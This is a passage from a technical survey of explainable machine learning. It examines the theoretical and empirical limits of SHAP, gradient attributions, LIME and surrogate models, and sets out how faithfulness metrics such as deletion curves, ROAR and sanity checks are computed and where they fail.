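A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem requires some background data outside the neighbourhood and a class of models that can combine any chosen behaviour near the input with linear pieces further away. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

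The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and adjusts the model elsewhere until the score comes out as desired. Suppose two bank networks use only the age of an applicant's accounts, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years across applicants. Between four and six years, one network outputs age/10, which rises with age, and the other outputs 1 − age/10, which falls. Both output 0.5 for an applicant whose accounts are five years old. With a single feature, completeness means the score equals 0.5 minus the network's mean output, so a score of +0.2 requires a mean of 0.3. A fifth of applicants fall between four and six years, where both networks average 0.5. If each network averages 0.25 on everyone else, both have a mean of 0.3 and give account age a score of +0.2. The applicant can't tell from this score whether older accounts would help. Linearity extends the argument to many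 features, because the proof can use a model that is a sum of one-feature functions and treat each function separately.

Here the explanation fails in the neighbourhood that the reader asked about, even if that neighbourhood is made smaller, whereas in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem the failure may be in a distant one. A gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough.

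The theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a very simple class, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, the input x = 1, and background data in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1, so their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. More generally, they prove that for suitable background data the sign is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time.

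### Tests on trained networks

They also ran experiments on five real tabular datasets, including wine origin and credit approval, and three real image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs. To find the true behaviour, they moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tried to infer from the attributions whether increasing the feature gave a higher output than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

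These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look, because of how the tests used the scores. To infer the direction, the test took a high score to mean that increasing the feature raises the output. But in a linear model with independent features, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show, the SHAP value of a feature is

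β × (x − the feature's mean)

where β is its slope. The score has the same sign as the slope only if x is above the mean, so the test's rule would fail for about half of all inputs even on a linear model. A reader who knows the mean could divide by the difference and recover the slope exactly. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this account. It did worse with each feature's mean as the baseline than with its minimum, and x minus the minimum is never negative. The sensitivity test has a similar weakness, since a feature at its mean gets a score of zero however steep its slope.

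The experiments therefore show that a common way of reading SHAP values fails on trained networks, but they don't rule out that a better-equipped reader could get information from the values. This reading matters in practice. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

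### Asking the network instead

They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change of up to δ in a feature can raise the output by ε, and knows that the output changes by at most L per unit change in the feature. If the output rises by ε at some point, this limit means that it is also noticeably raised at nearby points. A random query lands on such a point with probability q, so n queries detect the effect with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The test has no false positives.

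For ten features that may all change at once, with L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90%. Their formula sets q to (2ε/Lδ)¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, which assumes that the affected region lies wholly inside the range searched. If the region sits in a corner of the range, the factor of 2 disappears, q falls to about one in ten million, and the user needs some 22 million queries. For a single feature, eleven queries are enough even in that case. Direct querying therefore takes few queries for a question such as "would a slightly lower debt ratio help?" but may take too many to be practical for an open-ended search over many features. It also requires access to the network, which a refused applicant usually lacks.

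### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask the broader question of whether an explanation excludes any behaviour that was still possible once the reader knew the prediction. They represent what the reader already knows about the model as a class of functions F. Knowing the prediction at x₀ narrows F to the functions with that output at x₀, and knowing the explanation narrows it further to those that also have that explanation. The explanation is *informative* if, for some random samples of other inputs, the smaller class can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the larger one. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but uninformative by this definition.

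If F contains decision trees of any depth and the features are continuous, SHAP is uninformative. This follows from which outputs enter the formula. When SHAP removes some features and keeps others, it runs the model on inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. The only other quantity it uses is the mean output. Randomly chosen applicants almost never share an exact value with x₀ on a continuous feature, so their outputs can change without affecting the scores, as long as the mean stays the same. The proof works as follows:

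1. Take any finite set of other inputs and any outputs for them that the class allows.
2. Put a tiny leaf around each of these inputs, small enough to avoid every point that shares a value with x₀, and give it the chosen output.
3. Adjust the output in some other region, also away from those points, to restore the original mean.

The new tree gives the same prediction and SHAP values at x₀ as the old one, but its outputs elsewhere are whatever we chose. Explaining more inputs does not help, because the same construction works for any finite number of SHAP explanations. The result holds even for additive models whose one-feature functions are deep trees, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly in these models. Such functions can jump freely from one value to another, so knowing a feature's contribution at x₀ does not restrict its contribution elsewhere.

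If the tree's depth is limited, the construction eventually runs out of leaves. In the simplest case, the reader of the loan explanation knows that the bank's model is a tree with a single split. The model outputs 0.40 for the applicant, and the SHAP table gives an average output of 0.70. The other leaf must therefore output more than 0.70, which the prediction alone did not imply. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains informative for any fixed K. They choose a sample that uses every leaf, so the outputs on it force a mean that conflicts with the one the SHAP values imply.

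Correlation between features can remove even this benefit. Günther and colleagues prove that if two features are always equal, marginal SHAP is uninformative even for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid and average zero. Inputs where the two features differ never occur, but changing the model's outputs on them can cancel any difference in the scores.

Neither of the two results for trees covers a trained network. It has a fixed number of weights, so it is not arbitrarily complex, but the proof about shallow trees does not transfer to it either. The paper's definition counts an explanation as informative only if it makes some behaviour impossible. Making it improbable is not enough, and the paper leaves a probabilistic version to future work. An explanation can qualify by excluding a single pattern of outputs on a very large sample, which may be of no practical use. The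 paper describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and acknowledges that uninformative explanations can still be helpful hints in debugging.

They also suggest fixing this by supplying information about the model's stability along with the explanation. A gradient alone is uninformative for smooth functions whose gradient can change arbitrarily fast. It becomes informative if the reader also gets a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove this for gradients but not for SHAP, and applying the result requires establishing the limit for the network in question.

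The negative result also applies to surrogates. Günther and colleagues also analyse *anchors*, which are if-then rules with a stated precision. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as x₀. On trees of any depth, an anchor is informative if its precision is 100% and uninformative otherwise. By the same reasoning, for any finite list of applicants, a network could disagree with a 95%-fidelity surrogate on tiny regions around every one of them and still agree with it on 95% of the population. An imperfect surrogate can therefore guarantee only how often it matches the network, not that it does so for any particular applicant.

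### SHAP values as measures of relevance

Other counterexamples concern what the size of a score means. Kumar and colleagues consider f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the mean output is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. A person with this score might try to raise x further, which would lower the output because it is already at its maximum.

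They also show that when a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For f = x₁ × x₂ at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature's score is 0.5. But adding 1 to x₂ raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to x₁ raises it by 0.1.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares SHAP values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. The paper's example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The prediction to explain is the tree's output of 0 at (0,0,0,0).

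| Feature | Relevant? | Effect of changing it alone | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No | Output stays 0 | +0.172 |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | Yes | Output becomes 1 | −0.120 each |

When the other three features are 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of x₁. Yet x₁ has the largest score, because SHAP also averages over cases where the other features are unknown. When they are all unknown, learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output is never 1 when x₁ is 1.

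To see how common such conflicts are, they computed every prediction of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. The rate per prediction was lower, at 105,184 of 1,048,544, or about one in ten. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all, as in the example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

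In this example, x₁ does affect the average output, and SHAP measures its effect correctly. The example shows only that SHAP values can't be relied on to rank features by whether they determine this prediction, or by whether changing them would alter it. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore go too far when they conclude that the use of Shapley values in explanation is "fundamentally flawed". A surrogate can fail on the same function in a different way. A tree with a single leaf that always predicts 0 has a fidelity of 13/16, or 81%, but suggests that no feature matters.

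The proposed repairs each have a drawback. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva suggest a different importance measure that is consistent with logical relevance. They expect it to be efficient to compute in some settings, such as decision trees, but its relationship to Shapley values is unclear.

Another repair addresses redundant features. If we add an exact copy of b to the running example and use conditional SHAP, the score of a rises from 2.5 to 2.67, and b and its copy get 0.92 each, although the predictions don't change. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore differ just because one counts a duplicate as a separate feature. Other researchers proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the copy is known to be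 an effect of b, it gets zero and the original scores return. But the scores then depend on the analyst's causal knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

### A guarantee for readers of surrogates

The loan example assumed that a reader's mistakes in applying a surrogate were unrelated to the surrogate's own errors. A simple bound connects fidelity to simulatability without that assumption. Let r(x) be the output that a reader predicts for input x after applying the surrogate g. If the reader applies g correctly and g agrees with f, the prediction is right. A wrong prediction therefore requires a failure in at least one of these two steps, and the chance that at least one occurs is no more than the sum of their chances:

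Pr[r(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr[r(x) ≠ g(x)] + Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

If a surrogate matches the network on 90% of inputs and a reader applies the surrogate correctly on 85%, the reader's predictions match the network's on at least 100% − 10% − 15% = 75% of inputs. Agreement is exactly 75% when the reader and the surrogate never err on the same input. For a yes-or-no decision, agreement is 78% if their errors are independent. For numerical outputs, the root-mean-square error of the reader's predictions is similarly at most the reader's root-mean-square error in applying the surrogate plus the surrogate's own root-mean-square error.

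Unlike the results for SHAP, this bound needs no assumption about the network's complexity. A bank can measure fidelity on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants not used to fit the surrogate. If the surrogate matches the network's decision for 900 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true fidelity is at least 86%. The guarantee comes from querying the network on fresh inputs rather than from the form of the surrogate. SHAP scores could therefore have the same guarantee if someone added a rule for predicting other outputs from them and measured how often that rule was right.

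The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as those in the fidelity test, and both error rates must refer to those inputs. It does not carry over to subgroups. If the network refuses 20% of applicants and the surrogate disagrees with it on 10% of all applicants, those disagreements could all fall among the refused applicants, for whom the surrogate's fidelity would be only 50%. In general, the disagreement rate within a group can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share of all inputs.

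The bound does not cover counterfactual simulation unless the fidelity test includes altered inputs, because a surrogate that matches f on all the data can still be wrong on combinations that never occur there, as the additive surrogate was at (1,0). Applicants who use a surrogate to plan a change also tend to choose inputs just past its threshold rather than at random. The refused applicant, for example, stopped at a debt ratio of 39%, where even a small error in the threshold matters.

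### When a small surrogate exists

The bound is useful only if some surrogate is both accurate and small enough to read. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when decision trees built from a given set of simple questions can approximate a classifier. They prove that exactly one of the following is true for any classifier and set of questions:

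- The trees cannot approximate the classifier to arbitrary accuracy.
- They can, but no limit on depth, even one that grows with the desired accuracy, works for every distribution of inputs.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

There is thus no middle ground in which the required depth grows at some predictable rate for all distributions.

How closely a surrogate tree can match a network depends on the data and on the tests the tree may use. Suppose a network approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, both measured from 0 to 1, and each split in the tree may test only one of them. One such tree divides the debt range into k equal strips and, within each strip, approves applicants whose income is above the strip's midpoint. If income and debt are independent and evenly spread, this tree disagrees with the network on a share 1/(4k) of applicants.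 Three strips, or six leaves, give a fidelity of about 92%, while 99% requires 25 strips and 50 leaves. But if every applicant's income is almost equal to their debt, even the tree with 50 leaves matches only about half of the decisions, and for any fixed depth there is a population on which every tree of that depth does about as badly. A surrogate that may subtract debt from income needs only one split to match the network on everyone.

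## How faithfulness is measured by computer, and what the measures miss

Proofs deal with whole classes of models, so to check whether an explanation fits a particular trained network, researchers have to run the network and compare its behavior with the explanation. This is simplest for surrogates, because their outputs can be compared directly with the network's.

### Matching outputs and matching reasons

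The agreement rate, the form of fidelity used so far for yes-or-no decisions, is easy to misread when one decision is common. If the bank's network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95%. Agreement also ignores confidence, since repayment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to a loan. For numerical outputs, researchers use R², the share of variance that the surrogate reproduces:

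R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the network's mean output. A surrogate that always outputs this mean has an R² of zero. R² also depends on how varied the test inputs are. Suppose a surrogate's typical error is 0.05 for every kind of applicant. If the network's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 across all applicants, R² is 0.94. Among borderline applicants, whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.06, the same surrogate has an R² of 0.31.

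Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call a match between outputs *external fidelity*. They contrast it with *internal fidelity*, which requires the surrogate to reach its outputs for the same reasons as the target model and is much harder to assess. The usual check ranks the features by importance in each model and computes a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ:

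τ = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The tree that split only on home ownership had 95% external fidelity but would fail this check, because home ownership was not an input to the network. The check does not detect some other errors. On the correlated data without (1,0), the surrogate 6a + b had perfect fidelity but was wrong by 4 at (1,0). Its τ is also perfect, because both it and f depend more on a than on b. The check is also somewhat circular, since the network's importance ranking has to come from an attribution method and the result depends on the accuracy of those attributions.

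### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution has no outputs to compare, so researchers test it by removing the features with the highest scores and recording what the network does. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper that also introduced an attribution method for images, used this procedure:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a constant grey, a few more at each step, and record the network's probability for the original class.
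3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means the probability fell early, which counts in favour of the attribution. The *insertion* curve starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

The running example is small enough to compute by hand. The prediction is f(1,1) = 7, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. Each step removes half of the features, so the area is the sum of two strips of width ½:

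| Order of removal | None removed | One removed | Both removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 7 | 1 | 0 | ½ × (7 + 1)/2 + ½ × (1 + 0)/2 = 2.25 |
| b, then a | 7 | 2 | 0 | ½ × (7 + 2)/2 + ½ × (2 + 0)/2 = 2.75 |

Putting feature a first gives a better score. SHAP (2.5 and 2) and LIME with a narrow kernel (6 and 5) both do this, so both get 2.25. Because the curve depends only on the order of the features, it cannot show which method's numbers are closer to the truth.

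The area under the curve can also be misread. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for an albatross photograph as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognizes the albatross at all. That is right if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. But the area is also 0.27 if the probability falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches 0 when 54% of the pixels have been removed.

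The choice of replacement value matters more. At the input (1,0), f gives 2. If removed features become 0, removing a lowers the output to 0 and removing b changes nothing. If they become 1, removing a changes nothing and removing b raises the output to 7. A feature that already equals the replacement value always looks irrelevant. Petsiuk and colleagues found drawbacks in every option for images. Inserting pixels on a plain canvas can create false evidence, for example when an oval region leads the network to predict a balloon, so they start from a blurred image instead. They avoid blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

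Even with a fixed replacement value, deletion and insertion can favour different rankings. For example, a model might add 4 to its output if feature a is present and 6 if at least one of features b and c is present. Deletion favours removing a first, because removing b alone has no effect while c is present. Insertion favours restoring b first, because b alone brings back 6 of the 10 units. The two measures can also favour different methods in practice. *TimeREISE* (2022) reports that its attribution method for time series was best at deletion, while the noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods were better suited to insertion.

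### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often remove words in one block. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, defined two scores for a *rationale* r, which is a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction. With m(x) as the model's probability for the class it predicted on the full text x,

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

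sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning it loses little confidence when given only the rationale. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and average the results.

They also measured overlap with words that people had marked as evidence. Attention weights matched the human choices better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven, and the highest of any method on six. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random scores. Ranking methods by agreement with people can give nearly the reverse of the order found by ranking them by effect on the model.

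As with b and c above, comprehensiveness can give a score of zero to a word the model uses, because removing one of two redundant words changes nothing. Sufficiency gives such a word credit, as insertion did for b. But both measures rely on text fragments that the model never saw in training, and developers can exploit this to raise the scores without improving the explanations or the model. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), one such procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of medical trials, without changing the model's accuracy score. Without the procedure, LIME's explanations scored 0.16.

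### Removing and retraining

If deleting features lowers a network's output, the network may have lost information it needs, or it may handle inputs unlike those it was trained on badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). In every training and test image, they replace a chosen share of the pixels, those the attribution ranks highest, with the average colour. They then train a network from scratch on the altered images and measure its test accuracy. They consider an attribution better if this accuracy is lower.

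Their control experiment is strong evidence against deletion without retraining. They removed a random 90% of the pixels from each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from lost information. With retraining, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods clearly did better, and both combine many noisy estimates.

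ROAR requires a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the attribution explained, and the new network can use features that the old one ignored. If two features carry the same information, removing only one doesn't change accuracy, even if the original network relied on it heavily. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy after removing different fractions of the features, because a sudden drop may reveal a group of redundant features.

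Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. In a simplified version of their proof, the input is two random bits and the correct label is a copy of the first. Half of the networks to be explained rely on the first bit and half on the second, and a faithful map marks the bit each network uses. The test removes the marked bit and retrains the network. Accuracy is 50% if the first bit is removed, because the network can only guess, and 100% if the second is removed, so the faithful map averages 75%. A map that marks the first bit for every network gets 50%, which counts as better because lower accuracy is a better score, although the map contains no information about which bit any network uses.

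They then showed that something similar happens with real images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to correct other flaws in ROAR, in 78 of 81. This is apparently because using a smooth map removes connected regions, which can't be filled in from neighbouring pixels. The shape of the removed area matters even when it doesn't depend on the network. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels were right 71% of the time, against 28% when the missing half formed a single rectangle.

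### Planted answers

If the right explanation were known, scoring would be easy. Researchers therefore build artificial data in which only a planted region P determines the label, train a network on it, and measure how far the highlighted region E overlaps with P. One common score is the intersection over union:

overlap = |E ∩ P| / |E ∪ P|

Scoring an explanation by its overlap with a planted signal avoids altering inputs, but it assumes that an accurate network must use the whole planted region. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the planted signal covers 20 points of a time series and the network uses only the first ten. An explanation that marks exactly those ten gets an overlap of 0.5, while one that marks all 20 gets a perfect score even though the network doesn't use half of them. The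 score depends only on the explanation and the planted region, so it stays the same whichever network the explanation describes. Baer and colleagues add that overlap scores and removal scores can conflict for the same explanation.

Boxes that people draw around objects in photographs are a weaker substitute for planted regions. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score because the road lies outside the box.

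### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement: if the network changes completely, its explanations should change too. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new attribution maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. One of their measures of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation. For n pixels, where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i, it is

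ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Randomizing a network's weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Such maps cannot help anyone find a fault in a particular network, however sensible they look. Plain gradients passed the test, since their maps did change when the weights were randomized.

The Integrated Gradients maps stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but became uncorrelated when they kept them. For example, if scrambling turns scores of 3, −2 and 1 into −3, 2 and −1, the correlation is 1 for the absolute values and −1 for the signed scores. Someone who looks only at which pixels are bright would miss the change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a fast way of estimating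 SHAP values for networks, does respond to scrambled weights.

Passing the weight test proves little, because a program that draws random scores would also pass. Failing it is inconclusive too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. It may have failed earlier because an image with a single object leaves little else for a map to highlight, whatever the weights.

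### How far the methods disagree

None of these measures is reliable enough to settle which attribution is right, and this matters because different methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such conflicts. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so the researchers built their measures from ranks and signs. The simplest is

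feature agreement = (features in the top k of both explanations) / k

Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Two other measures compare the order of all the features, or of a set the user chooses.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to tabular, text and image models. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. For a network that predicts criminal risk scores from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Agreement on which features were in the top five was somewhat higher, but even two random rankings of seven features would share 71% of their top five on average.

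On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures slopes and the second measures slopes multiplied by inputs, a difference shown earlier with the linear model 2a + b. Much of the conflict is therefore between methods that correctly measure different things. In other cases, the unit of explanation seems to matter. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on image patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

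Users who don't know what each method measures can only guess which explanation to trust when methods disagree. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way of deciding. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. Users then face fewer conflicts, but the training changes the network being explained, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

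### Stating the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a common form for all such tests. The title refers to a brain-scanning study from 2009, in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate whose job is to answer causal queries about the network, such as "what would the output be if this feature were 0?" The error of an explanation e is

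L(e) = E[ D(q(f), S(q)) ], with the query q drawn from μ

where q(f) is the network's true answer, S(q) is the answer implied by e, D measures the difference, and μ states which queries matter and how much. If the queries ask only for decisions on ordinary inputs and D counts mistakes, L is one minus the agreement rate. A deletion test uses different queries.

In the data without (1,0), the surrogate 6a + b has no error on ordinary queries. If a tenth of the queries concern (1,0), its mean squared error becomes 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. The paper also requires researchers to check whether a task is *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation of the permitted kind has the lowest error. With ordinary queries alone, 6a + b is the only additive model that fits these data, so the task is identifiable, but 6a + b is still wrong at (1,0). If depth-two trees are permitted, trees with any value at (1,0)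 fit equally well. When several explanations tie like this, the paper recommends reporting all of them or adding queries that distinguish them.

It also turns the scrambling test into a statistical one. The researcher runs the same method on randomised copies of the network and checks whether the result for the trained network stands out. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The researcher can still choose queries that favour a preferred method, but has to declare the choice.

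Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, *agreement*, requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

|observed change in output − change implied by the scores| ≤ ξ

The second, *validity*, requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model met in training. Agreement depends heavily on which interventions count. For f(1,1) in the running example, with 0 as the value of an absent feature, the drops in output are:

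| Features removed | Observed drop | LIME, narrow kernel (6 and 5) | SHAP, baseline (0,0) (4 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| b | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 11 | 7 |

With a tolerance of 1, LIME is faithful for the two single removals, and SHAP is faithful only for the joint removal. A surrogate tree of depth two would be faithful for all three.

Validity addresses the problem of off-distribution inputs, which affects most of the measures above. Explanations that rely on such inputs can be manipulated, so validity matters for security as well as accuracy. To achieve it, Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, on text in which a special mask token randomly replaces some of the words. Masking a word to test its importance then gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. A bank whose network never saw missing features would have to retrain it first,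 and the explanations would then describe the new network. Madsen and colleagues think their approach can also work in finetuning, a shorter round of further training, but with weaker guarantees.

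## How closely SHAP and surrogate models reproduce a network

SHAP scores add up to the network's output only for the input they explain, so using them to predict its output for another input requires an extra rule. Comparisons between SHAP and surrogate models therefore depend on the rule the researchers supply.

### SHAP curves against distilled curves

The most direct comparison is an early one. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on five tabular datasets. They distilled each network into an additive model, built from small trees or from splines, and compared it with three other sets of curves. For one of these they averaged the SHAP values at each value of a feature. The others came from partial dependence and from averaging Gradient × Input in the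 same way. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each explanation as a predictor of the network's output:

| Explanation | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, small trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Averaged SHAP values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
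| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Gradient × Input | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The units differ between datasets, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. All the numbers come from this workshop paper. The main table of the longer 2023 journal version gives errors on the true labels instead.

The distilled models have the lowest error on every dataset, but the test favours them. Tan and colleagues fitted them by minimising the squared difference from the network's outputs, then ranked all the explanations by the same measure on new inputs. SHAP values are not computed to minimise that difference, and Tan and colleagues averaged them into curves for the comparison, which made them much less accurate. The averaged curves missed the true loan scores by 5.10, while sums of individual SHAP values missed them by 1.99, close to the network's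 own error of 1.91. However, this lower error does not show that SHAP can predict the network's output, because computing the individual values for an input requires running the network on that input, which already gives the output.

Correlated features alone do not explain the size of the loan gap. When features are independent, averaged SHAP values and partial dependence both give the best possible additive model, so distillation could beat them only through estimation error. Correlation removes that guarantee. But on the same loan data, the workshop paper also reports errors of only 1.15 for the distilled trees and 1.28 for averaged SHAP when the network has a single hidden layer of eight units.

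A likely reason is that partial dependence, and usually SHAP too, runs the network on combinations of features that no borrower has. A large network can give stranger outputs on these combinations than a small one, and the distilled model is never trained on them. If so, the SHAP curves contain information about the network's behavior on unusual inputs, which a test on ordinary borrowers does not measure.

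On the FICO data, many of the curves were almost straight, so the methods gave similar results. Tan and colleagues checked 16 features that were each supposed to affect the credit prediction in one direction. Fifteen did, but the effect of the time since the applicant last opened an account went in the wrong direction. All the methods showed this, so the choice of explanation made no difference for this kind of check.

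Low error on outputs does not prove that a curve has the right shape, so in the workshop paper Tan and colleagues also tested whether the distilled curves would show a planted pattern. They grouped blood oxygen and breathing rate into the ranges that doctors use, trained a pneumonia network on the groups, and distilled it into a surrogate that received the original continuous measurements instead. The surrogate's curves still had steps at the boundaries between ranges.

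### Trees and their size

The 2023 version of the study includes trees, which can represent interactions, and additive models with extra terms for pairs of features. The table below gives the error on the true labels for the first two datasets (lower is better) and the AUC for the other three (higher is better). AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

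| Model | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Additive surrogate | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Additive surrogate with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |
| Surrogate tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that explanations that include interactions, such as trees, tend to be more accurate than additive ones. But in their table, the tree beats the plain additive model on only two of the five datasets.

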